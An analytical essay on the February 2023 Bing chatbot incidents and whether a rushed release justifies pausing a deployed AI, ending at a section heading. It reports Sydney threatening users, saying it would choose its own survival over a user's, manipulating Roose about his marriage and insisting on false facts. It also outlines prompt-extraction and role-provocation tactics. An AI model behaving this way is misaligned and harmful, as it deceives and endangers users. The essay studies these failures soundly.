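# Whether a rushed release is reason enough to pause a deployed AI system, and the 2023 debate over pausing chatbots

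## How the chatbots of early 2023 were released and what went wrong

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and opened it to a limited group of users. Within days some of them had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or professed love for them. Critics accused Microsoft of rushing the release to get ahead of Google, and the argument soon spread to the whole industry. Some people wanted Microsoft to take the chatbot offline at once, while Microsoft preferred to limit and repair it as people continued to use it. Others wanted companies to hold back such products until governments had written rules for them, and still others wanted a halt to the training of stronger models.

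Few of the critics doubted that the companies were in a hurry. The disagreement was over whether haste alone is enough reason to pause an AI system that people are already using, or is only one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

The software behind these products is a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every candidate that could follow:

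$$p(x_t \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To produce a reply, the computer picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The probabilities come from training, in which developers feed the model an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, and adjust billions of internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Programmers don't write rules for answering questions about marriage or what year it is.

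A model fresh from this training, called a base model, makes a poor assistant because it continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. They can train it to imitate the assistant's side of sample conversations. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply people prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce replies that score well. OpenAI used both methods on ChatGPT. Finally, the developer puts hidden instructions before every conversation. Bing's software also added the results of web searches.

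The model's input at each step is the whole conversation so far, which explains much of what happened in February 2023. A quarrel in the transcript makes another quarrelsome line more probable, and a question about dark desires makes a story about them more probable. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compared the process to improvised theatre, where a performer takes up whatever premise a partner offers. Fine-tuning narrows the range of characters the model can play, but nobody can list in advance all the scenes that users will set up. The result is erratic behaviour, meaning output that the developer did not intend and cannot reliably predict.

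### Five responses to a misbehaving system

A deployed system is an AI model that people outside the company can use, even if only in a limited preview, so Bing's chatbot was deployed from its first day. When such a system misbehaves, people who call for a "pause" may mean quite different things.

| Response | What changes | What people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Product pause | The company takes the system, or one of its functions, out of use for a time and intends to bring it back | Nothing of the paused product or function |
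| Restriction | The company allows less freedom, for example shorter conversations or fewer users | The product, in a narrower form |
| Rollback | The company replaces a faulty version with the previous one | The service, on the older version |
| Deployment moratorium | Companies stop the wide release of a whole class of AI products until stated conditions hold | Whatever the terms of the moratorium exempt |
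| Training pause | Developers stop building stronger models | Every existing product |

Microsoft could have ordered a product pause in an afternoon without asking anyone, but a training pause works only if rival laboratories agree to it or a government compels them. The two pauses also address different dangers, because a training pause would not have changed the Bing chatbot and taking the chatbot offline would not have affected the next model. Microsoft's stated approach was iterative deployment, releasing a system in stages so that faults found in use can guide repairs.

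### From ChatGPT to the end of April 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.
- January 2023: Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, following earlier ones in 2019 and 2021, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the US Senate.
- 6 February: Google announced a chatbot of its own, Bard, and opened it to a small group of testers, according to the website Neuron Makers.
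- 7 February: Microsoft launched the preview of the new Bing. India soon became one of its top three markets, according to Eastern Eye's *India among top markets for AI-powered Bing preview*.
- 16 February: the New York Times published the columnist Kevin Roose's conversation with the chatbot. A day later Microsoft limited the length of conversations.
- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, and advised users to take "great care" with it, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft confirmed that Bing was already running on it.
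- 16 March: the wait to join the Bing preview had shrunk to almost nothing, Fortune (2023) found.
- 21 March: Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain.
- 22 March: an open letter called for a six-month halt to the training of models stronger than GPT-4.
- 31 March: Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, which went offline there until 28 April.

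The Bing preview came 69 days after ChatGPT's release, but Microsoft had probably started building it before ChatGPT came out. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with the company the previous summer, which would have given Microsoft about half a year to build the product. The dates alone don't show whether Microsoft brought forward a launch it was already preparing or kept to its plan.

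### What Bing's chatbot did

In one of the first exchanges to circulate, a user asked for cinema times for *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022. The chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet, because the year was still 2022, and it held to this when the user objected. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told testers who tried to correct the date to "change their attitude". The user had not provoked the chatbot, only asked a search engine an ordinary question and pointed out an error.

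The case of Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, is less clear-cut. He had got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and had published them. When he later asked it what it thought of him, its web search turned up what he had done, and its replies treated him as a threat. In one, it said that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would "probably choose my own". TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* singled out that line. Von Hagen was certainly testing the system, but people do look themselves up in search engines, and the hostile premise came from the search results as well as his questions.

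*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes the two-hour conversation, on the evening of 14 February, that made the front page. Roose published the transcript along with the column. He began by asking the chatbot for its code name, Sydney, and its operating rules. Then he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that a person hides. The chatbot first replied that it did not know whether it had one. Roose asked it to try, and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It was only after that request that the chatbot produced the lines that the newspapers quoted, about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive, and it introduced them as what its shadow self would feel if it had one. When further questions drew out a fantasy about engineering a virus and stealing nuclear access codes, a safety filter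 deleted the message.

Roose heavily provoked the chatbot in the first hour, and he admitted pushing it "out of its comfort zone". The second hour is harder to attribute to provocation. The chatbot declared its love for him unprompted and kept returning to it while he tried to change the subject. When he wrote that he was happily married, it replied that he was not. He asked for help buying a garden rake, and it gave sensible advice before declaring its love again. A user who wanted an ordinary conversation again had to close the window or start a new chat.

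Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had produced these replies, though he thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. Ribas gave a similar explanation in a post a few days later: "Very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). This fits how language models work and probably explains much of what happened in Roose's second hour with the chatbot. It explains less of the argument about the year, which was far shorter and started from a simple factual mistake.

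These examples don't show how often the chatbot behaved like this, because people post screenshots when a search engine threatens them, not when it answers normally. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists a run of episodes from mid-February, but such a list can't show how many conversations they came from. Fifty alarming screenshots could come from a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred thousand, or from one that affects one in a hundred and that most users ignored. Microsoft had the figures to tell which, but Scott said only that the vast majority of conversations in testing were shorter and more focused than Roose's. The examples do establish that the fault existed and that a user could run into it without looking for it.

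### A complaint from India

A release is rushed if competition or a deadline set its date and the company cut testing short, overruled a warning or skipped a review along the way. The competition is easy to show. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge on launch day that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. The shortcuts are harder to show, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality. Some comes from documents or named people with direct knowledge, some comes from unnamed sources in news reports, and some is inferred from what happened.

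On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot called Sydney. According to the post, the chatbot turned rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, its replies included "You are irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quoted more from the thread, including a passage where the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and beyond feedback. According to Semafor, another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and the customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint.

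The complaint's existence is documented. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison noted in July 2025 that an archived copy remained. The quoted replies are a little less certain, since Mollman pointed out that Fortune could not confirm them independently. But they closely resemble the replies American users got three months later, and Gupta could hardly have copied a style of misbehaviour that was not yet well known.

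Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, claimed in his newsletter that Microsoft knew, while Al-Sibai wrote more cautiously in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* that the company may have been aware. Both claims are inferences. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", though Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. If he is right, the complaint reached Microsoft's website but never reached anyone who could act on it. Microsoft would then have failed to listen rather than overruled a warning, although a company in less of a hurry might have searched its own forum before launch. The complaint also weakens Scott's remark to Roose that such faults "would be impossible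 to discover in the lab", because Microsoft was already running the chatbot outside the lab and a user had found the fault there.

### The India test and the Deployment Safety Board

The complaint did not establish which model people in India had been talking to, and Microsoft's answers have changed. In February 2023, a spokesperson quoted by Mollman said that Sydney was the old code name for a chat feature that used "earlier models", and that Microsoft began testing it in India in late 2020. Most readers would have concluded that the Indian chatbot was more primitive than the new Bing.

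In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April, told the New York Times about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models for major risks before release. He said some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests in India had used a then-unreleased version of GPT-4, and he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing "acting strangely toward users" and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied these claims. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

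The evidence for this claim was weak at first. Kokotajlo was a named source, but he was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. The evidence became much stronger in 2025, when the Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book on OpenAI by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint board, and an independent member of OpenAI's own board of directors heard about it from an employee after a meeting. Another summary of the extract, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director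 Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one.

The reversal came in April 2026, after the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the joint board, and Microsoft then confirmed the test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". A month later Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at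 Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

The 2023 statement could be literally true even if the 2026 confirmation is correct. A feature that ran on earlier models in late 2020 could have been running on GPT-4 two years later, and Parakhin described a series of gradual changes from one of Microsoft's own models to OpenAI's best. The statement was accurate about the start of the tests but left out the important part. Shaw's 2024 denial, however, contradicts the confirmation, so either he was misinformed or the confirmation is wrong. It is hard to see why Microsoft would falsely confirm something so unflattering.

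The use of GPT-4 in India is therefore documented, with the small reservation that Madhyamam Online reports Microsoft's confirmation second-hand and does not quote it. The evidence that the test lacked approval is slightly weaker. Microsoft's confirmation, as relayed, covers the test but not the missing approval. Campbell's testimony is better evidence than an anonymous tip, but everyone who has described the bypass comes from OpenAI's side, and several of them probably learned of it from the same colleagues, so there are fewer independent witnesses than reports.

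The claim has two easily missed limits. Nothing ties Gupta's conversation to GPT-4 in particular, because nobody has published when the Indian service changed models. The bypass also concerns only the test in India, and Microsoft maintains that a review took place for the February 2023 launch. In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit later that year, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the joint board's processes in 2021 and had used them for GPT-4. This seems inconsistent with Shaw's remark that a "predecessor" of the board had approved the product, since a board with working processes in 2021 should not have needed a predecessor in 2023. The discrepancy may only reflect a change of name.

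### Warnings and emails inside Microsoft

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the February launch to slow down, because putting the model into Bing without more training could lead to inaccurate or bizarre answers. The Journal attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the relationship. When TheWrap asked Microsoft about the claim, a spokesperson said the company does not comment on "rumors or speculation". Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* drew on the same Journal article, so it is not independent confirmation. If the report is accurate, it is the most damaging evidence about the launch, since the model's developer predicted the specific fault and Microsoft launched anyway. However, OpenAI employees had some reason to tell such a story after Bing had embarrassed both companies.

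An email from Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, is better documented but less relevant to the launch. The New York Times, which had seen the email, quoted it in an April 2023 article by Nico Grant and Karen Weise on how Microsoft and Google had chosen speed over caution. Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company into a new market tends to win it for good. The email is good evidence of how one senior executive thought about speed. But he sent it in March, a month after the Bing preview opened, so it can't show that anyone cut short the testing before that release.

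There is also evidence that Microsoft did not simply skip testing. Its paper for the summit describes extensive red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, first on the model together with OpenAI and then in numerous rounds on Bing itself before the preview. A separate group of testers looked for problems that might come up in innocent use. Microsoft also describes the preview as a precaution, since it limited the number of users while faults came to light. These are the company's own descriptions, without figures for how many people tested the chatbot or for how long. It is still puzzling that the people testing innocent use either never got into an argument like the one about the year, or did and judged it acceptable.

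### The risk evaluation of Google's Bard

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, said the company had built a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI released one, but held it back because its answers were not always right and it had some safety problems (Hindustan Times, *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because*, 2026). Google launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT's release. An article on the site of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, treats ChatGPT as the probable cause, and quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, on "a race to the bottom". Competition probably brought the launch forward, though this is an inference.

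Grant and Weise reported that two members of Google's responsible innovation group submitted a risk evaluation of Bard in March 2023 and recommended blocking its release. Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Bloomberg reported later in April that she had overruled the evaluation. It also quoted employees who had tried Bard before launch, including one who had called it "a pathological liar". Gennai disputed the account of her actions, telling the Times that Bard was an experiment, that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the evaluation.

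Her reply partly confirms the anonymous report. She agreed that she had changed the evaluation, and she did not claim that the reviewers had favoured a launch. Any judgment of whether she weakened or improved the document still depends on the two unnamed people. On the question of haste, the Bard case is nevertheless clearer than the Bing case, because it has identifiable reviewers, a written recommendation and a superior who removed it days or weeks before the release. But Bard was the tamer chatbot. It made factual errors, one of them in Google's own launch advertisement, but there was no equivalent of Roose's conversation with Bing and no stream of threats and love letters.

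### Which model Bing was running

In February 2023, while Microsoft was still declining to name the model behind Bing, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, suggested that it was an early GPT-4 prepared in a hurry, and not, as people had assumed, something like ChatGPT's model with a search engine attached. In this account, Bing behaved so differently from ChatGPT because Microsoft had fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, perhaps including old chatbot data full of small talk and bickering, and had left out the RLHF that made ChatGPT even-tempered. Live search results then made each conversation less predictable.

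The first part turned out to be right. Minutes after OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that the new Bing was "running on GPT-4, customized for search". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023), the company said that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had used "an early version" of the model. The 2026 confirmation about India also fits the hypothesis, since it means that Microsoft had GPT-4, and users had access to it, during 2022.

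Nobody has confirmed Gwern's claim about RLHF. The Journal's report of a warning about too little training supports it, as does the contrast with OpenAI's own release. Outside testers of GPT-4 told the Financial Times (2023) that its responses had become considerably safer while they were testing it, and many of them thought OpenAI's assessment before the launch had been rigorous. Bing's users seem to have got the model before that work was complete. However, a December 2023 New Yorker account, which relied largely on sources at Microsoft, mentions RLHF as part of Bing's preparation. Microsoft may have used some RLHF, but not enough. That would reconcile most of the evidence, but it is a guess.

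The unconfirmed part determines whether haste was to blame. If Microsoft left out a known step to save time, then haste caused the threats and love letters, and a few more months would probably have prevented them. But if the model behaved that way despite the usual training, the training method was at fault, and waiting until summer to launch might have produced the same chatbot.

### Haste and hazard

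How hastily a company made and launched a product is a separate matter from the hazard it poses, which depends on what the product does to people, how often and how badly. The replies that Gupta reported would have been just as unpleasant if the Deployment Safety Board had approved the India test. Roose's transcript would read the same if Microsoft had tested for another two years and missed the same fault. And if Gennai did water down the evaluation of Bard, that did not make Bard's answers any worse.

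A rushed release is mainly a reason to worry about hazards that nobody has found yet. If a company skipped a review or launched despite a warning, outsiders have less reason to believe that it looked for those hazards and found none. How much less depends on what the review would have caught, and on whether enough people have since used the system for long enough to find it themselves.

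## The case for taking the product offline at once

Around 15 February 2023, about a week into the Bing preview, a petition called "Unplug The Evil AI Right Now" appeared on Change.org. Someone writing as Eneasz posted it on LessWrong, a forum whose members had worried about advanced AI for years. The New York Times had not yet published Roose's conversation, so the first people to sign were presumably reacting to screenshots like those of the argument about the year and the threats to von Hagen.

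The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quoted the petition a day later in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, and signed it. The passages he quoted give two reasons. First, the petitioners wrote that Microsoft "cares more about the potential profits of a search engine" than about honouring a commitment to unplug any AI that acts erratically. Hoel doesn't say where Microsoft had made such a commitment. Second, they thought that if this system stayed on, it would become less and less likely that "any AI will ever be turned off for any reason", so Microsoft had to set the precedent now. Neither reason depends on the chatbot having hurt anyone, and the second mainly concerns later systems.

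Hoel didn't think Sydney was coherent or intelligent enough to threaten the world either, but he was alarmed that a large company had released something so plainly unstable, and that a far more capable successor might have similar hidden faults. He thought the public and governments should decide whether companies may build such systems, and that only panic and outrage would get them to act, as with climate change. He conceded that the petition might be overblown or even tongue-in-cheek, as he thought early activism usually is.

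A week later, in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, Hoel called for slower research at the few companies able to build such models. Regulation, public criticism and legal liability for what chatbots write would bring this about. Switching off Bing's chatbot would have done little to slow research directly, since OpenAI could have kept training its next model. Hoel wanted something closer to a training pause, and the petition was a way to start building pressure for it.

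### Journalists and researchers who wanted a pause

Malcolm McMillan gave a more practical reason in Tom's Guide's *Bing ChatGPT goes off the deep end*. Scott had told Roose that faults like these would be impossible to discover in the lab, and McMillan answered that maybe Microsoft should "press pause and do just that". Several writers had drawn alarming replies from the chatbot within days, which looked to him like a pattern. This is a decent argument, because paid testers could presumably have done what a handful of journalists did in a week. One of his examples is weak, though. He gave the chatbot the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway tram kills one person instead of five, and was disturbed by how quickly it chose to save the five, but most people make the same choice.

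Erica Mealy, a computer scientist quoted in University of the Sunshine Coast's *Why the behavior of the Bing search chatbot is a serious threat*, said it was time to consider "shutting this experiment down". She cited the chatbot's threats, the talk of nuclear codes, and research showing that people trust technology too readily. Elon Musk agreed with a user who wanted the chatbot shut down, calling it "clearly not safe yet", according to Futurism's *The Bingularity*. But by 20 February, Musk was praising the same chatbot as "based" for comparing a journalist to Hitler, according to Hetzner's *‘Based AI’* (2023).

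Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, was the most specific about who might be harmed. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing*, quoted her warning that such a system could persuasively urge someone to take their own life or to drink bleach. Mitchell worried about children and about people who are unstable or easily persuaded. This is probably the best reason anyone gave for acting quickly, because it concerns the existing product and requires no assumptions about future AI. Many vulnerable people use search engines, and they are less likely than a technology columnist to dismiss a chatbot that insists their marriage is loveless. But Olson cited no case of such harm from Bing, and Mitchell suggested a simpler tool that summarises search results, which would mean restricting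 the product rather than taking it offline.

### The argument in premises

Nobody in February 2023 set the case out formally, but the reasons that these critics gave fit together like this:

1. Microsoft rushed the release. (Haste)
2. The chatbot's threats and insults show that Microsoft does not control it. (Behaviour)
3. The pressures that caused the haste will also delay any admission of a serious fault, so Microsoft's decision to keep the chatbot running is poor evidence that it is safe. (Haste)
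4. A company should not offer the public a system that it does not control. (A value judgement, which concerns neither)

Therefore Microsoft should withdraw the chatbot now.

The behaviour premise and the value judgement are enough to support the conclusion without the premises about haste, which are not enough by themselves. Google seems to have rushed Bard too, but Bard was tamer and provoked no comparable campaign. Haste does give outsiders a reason to distrust Microsoft's judgement about whether to stop. That affects how long they should wait for the company to act, but it matters much less if the behaviour is harmless.

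Microsoft's own technology chief could not explain the chatbot's replies to Roose, which is good evidence that the company did not understand them. The LessWrong post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* argued that Microsoft did not control the system, citing its first remedy, a cap on the length of conversations. If the company had been able to correct the model itself, it would not have needed to cut people off after a few messages. That is a fair inference about the model, but a company can control a product without controlling the model inside it. A crude cap that prevents most of the threats would be enough for a search engine, though it would do little to reassure anyone worried about a more capable successor.

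The evidence that competitive pressure would delay an admission of fault is mixed. Olson asked Microsoft whether it would roll the system back for further testing and got no answer. In a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #1*, Gwern took Microsoft's failure to shut the chatbot down as a sign of "what intense pressure there must be from the top". This reasoning is close to circular, because Microsoft would also have left the chatbot running if it had sincerely judged the fault to be minor. Microsoft did quickly admit a problem of tone. On 15 February it acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes answered in "a style we didn't intend", but it added that most users would not run into this and did not treat it as a reason to withdraw the chatbot. Whether Microsoft delayed an admission depends on how serious one thinks the fault was.

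### Challenger's O-rings

A reader of the LessWrong post compared Bing's odd behaviour to the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed that accident to the "normalization of deviance", the process by which an organisation comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable.

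The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Concerns about the rings began in the late 1970s, according to Astronomy. When gas first eroded a ring in flight, engineers investigated and thought they understood the cause. It happened again a few launches later, but a second ring behind the first held each time. NASA could have stopped flying while it redesigned the joint, but it waived the requirements that governed the rings, as Retro Report recounts. Its staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", in Vaughan's words. They also sealed the joints with heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as tolerable. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about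 the cold but lacked the data to persuade the managers. According to the official finding, summarised in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the cold stiffened the rings, so they sealed too slowly and hot gas got through.

When a shuttle landed safely with a damaged ring, the damage was a sign that the joint did not work as designed, but NASA's managers wrongly took it as a sign that the shuttle could cope with damage.

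In the Bing case, an early complaint from India apparently went unheeded. When the same behaviour appeared in America, Microsoft described it as rare and as a matter of style. If a cap on conversation length stops new screenshots of the behaviour but nobody knows why the model produced it, the cap may only be hiding the fault.

But the comparison fails where it matters most for an immediate shutdown, because nobody could describe how Bing's insults would lead to a catastrophe caused by Bing. Engineers could describe how an O-ring's erosion, a partial failure, would lead to its complete failure, which would destroy the shuttle. If Bing's behaviour did lead to a catastrophe, it would be through later, more powerful systems whose makers had grown used to ignoring odd behaviour. Normalization also takes time, and NASA flew with damaged seals for years, while the Bing preview was a week old, so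 the most anyone could claim was that the process might be starting. And NASA's warnings circulated mostly among engineers and managers, whereas Bing's were on the front page of the New York Times, which makes it harder for an organisation to get used to them quietly.

Vaughan's work also supports the premise about haste less than people who cite Challenger may expect. According to a 2005 summary of her book by the American health-research agency AHRQ, she looked beyond the familiar explanation that managers under schedule pressure overrode the engineers, and examined how knowledge was isolated in separate parts of the organisation and how its culture explained away unwelcome test results. Schedule pressure contributed to the accident, but NASA might well have made the same mistake with more time. If so, giving Microsoft another six months would not have fixed the problem that the comparison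 is meant to reveal.

### Small risks that add up

Another reader of the petition thought its opponents were asking the wrong question. They had asked how likely this chatbot was to cause a catastrophe, and the answer was obviously close to zero. The better question, in this reader's view, was how likely a catastrophe was at some point in a long series of releases, each a little riskier than the last, if nobody ever pressed the stop button. If release number $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one among $n$ releases is

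$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If twenty releases each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance that all of them pass safely is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. A company that looked at each release separately would see a 99% chance of success every time.

Small risks add up across releases, and they add up faster if each release is riskier than the last. Suppose the first release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second 0.2%, and so on. By the 37th release, a catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened, even though that release's own risk is only 3.7% and wouldn't look especially dangerous.

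The formula is exact if each $p_i$ means the chance of catastrophe from that release given that all the earlier ones went well. If it means the risk of each release considered alone, the formula also requires the releases to be independent, and they probably aren't. Successive chatbots share training methods, data and often the same developer. If all twenty depended on a single unknown fact, such as whether the usual training method is safe, they would be either all harmless or all catastrophic. The total risk would then be 1%, and the first release would show which was true. If instead no two of the twenty could ever cause a catastrophe together, the risks would add up to 20%. So the 18% is near the top of the possible range, and shared causes would lower it. But a good record for weak systems is little evidence that much stronger ones are safe, so the reader's assumption of rising risk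 is reasonable.

This argument gives little reason to stop one particular release. Cancelling one of the twenty lowers the total risk from 18.2% to 17.4%, whereas a rule that halves the risk of every release lowers it to about 9.5%. Cancelling Bing would lower the total even less, because almost everyone in the debate put its own risk of catastrophe far below 1%. The argument therefore favours a standing rule about when to stop, and it supports switching off the Bing chatbot only if that would help to establish such a rule. This is what the petitioners meant by a precedent. Haste affects the total only by raising some of the $p_i$, and the formula can't show whether it does.

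### The objections on LessWrong

The main objector in the comments thought that Sydney posed no real immediate danger and that Microsoft could reasonably keep improving it with feedback from a test period. Even a temporary shutdown would damage Microsoft's reputation, the objector argued, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just fallen about 8% after a much smaller embarrassment with its own chatbot. A petition against an "evil AI" would also look like a false alarm to the people the signatories hoped to convince about the dangers of AI. The objector thought it would be enough to point out that the product was not doing what Microsoft wanted.

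The objector was right that there was no immediate danger of catastrophe. Microsoft left the chatbot running and none followed. But this doesn't address Mitchell's worry about vulnerable users, which the LessWrong debate barely discussed.

The reader who had brought up Challenger replied that if admitting a fault is expensive, companies will avoid doing so and keep tinkering long after a reasonable outsider would have shut the product down. The cost of a shutdown is certain and immediate, while the catastrophe it might prevent is abstract and far off. This is a good reason to think Microsoft was a poor judge of its own case, but its decision could still have been right. The example of Alphabet is also less relevant than either side assumed. Its shares fell after its chatbot made a public mistake, and Google had not withdrawn anything, so the episode shows that a visible fault is costly but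 not whether a shutdown would raise or lower that cost.

One defender of the petition answered the charge of crying wolf by suggesting that the petition was meant to fail, as evidence against the common assumption that society will stop a dangerous AI once it behaves alarmingly. If campaigners raise the alarm over an AI that openly threatens its users and nobody responds, they can say that the assumption is wrong. Objectors replied that it proves little when people ignore a clearly false alarm. This seems right, since people would have ignored this petition whether society had excellent safeguards or none. One signatory came to agree with the objectors, withdrew the signature and advised others not to seize on the first signs of a problem.

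*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* prompted a parallel argument. It was written by someone with no status to lose, who volunteered to panic in public in the hope that more respectable people would follow. A sceptic replied that Bing was about as capable as one would expect GPT-4 to be, and that the only real news was how careless Microsoft and OpenAI had been. The sceptic thought sounding the alarm would not work yet, because nobody could use the chatbot to show an outsider why it threatened humanity. Someone else answered that the alarm had been ringing for years and that many people finally heard it with Bing.

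How much credibility people lose by raising a false alarm depends on what they claimed. "This product threatens its users and its maker can't explain why" was true in February 2023, and no later event could have discredited anyone who said it. "Unplug the evil AI" would be judged by whether the AI turned out to be evil. The petitioners had a defensible complaint about an unstable product, but they gave it a title that suited a different and much weaker complaint.

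They also did not say how long the chatbot should stay off, at least in the lines Hoel quoted. McMillan's pause was for more testing, so it had an obvious end. One commenter on LessWrong would accept only a temporary shutdown, arguing, unusually, that even a simple AI may have some right to go on existing. Another replied that Sydney was merely a character the model was playing.

### Tay, Lee Luda and Galactica

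Companies had switched off misbehaving chatbots before. In *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing*, Marcus mentioned the petition and recalled two such chatbots, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica. A third was Lee Luda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab had given the personality of a young woman.

| Chatbot | What prompted the withdrawal | Time until withdrawal | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
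| Tay (Microsoft, March 2016) | Racist and misogynistic posts on Twitter, after users had sent it similar ones | 16 hours | Only briefly and by accident, a week later |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab, withdrawn January 2021) | Abusive remarks about minorities, and complaints that the company had trained it on people's private messages | About three weeks | Yes, in a revised version in 2022 |
| Galactica (Meta, November 2022) | Confident but false scientific writing | Three days, for the public demonstration | No, although researchers could still download the model |

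Only Lee Luda's withdrawal turned out to be a product pause. Microsoft said it would restore Tay once it could better anticipate malicious users, but it never did and later released a different chatbot.

These cases help the petitioners in one way, by showing that a company can take a chatbot offline within days and survive, and that Microsoft had done so itself. In an article that Fortune (2023) published three days after the Bing launch, Scott called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" in the company's work on AI and said that Microsoft had had to solve such problems to avoid repeating its mistakes.

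Earlier withdrawals, such as Tay's, also weaken the claim about precedent. The precedent already existed in February 2023, so the petitioners can only have feared that it would lapse now that chatbots had become valuable. That fear had some basis. *Bing Unbound*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the earlier incidents came from research projects, while Bing's chatbot was central to Microsoft's plan to take business from Google. Withdrawing Tay caused Microsoft some embarrassment but lost it almost no revenue. But the petitioners' literal prediction, that no AI would ever go offline if Bing's chatbot did not, proved false within seven weeks, when ChatGPT went offline in Italy. A regulator had to force that withdrawal, which fits the petitioners' low opinion of what companies do voluntarily.

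The faults were different too. Tay insulted whole groups of people publicly on Twitter, after its users had set out to corrupt it. Bing's chatbot mostly misbehaved in private conversations, with people who could close the window. Gwern dismissed the Tay scandal as largely a media invention, and if that is right, Microsoft's fastest withdrawal was an overreaction. Even on the usual account, the complaint that ended each of the three was about what the chatbot wrote or, with Lee Luda, also about whose messages had gone into it, and the people complaining did not have to show that the release had been rushed.

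## The case for keeping the product running while repairing it

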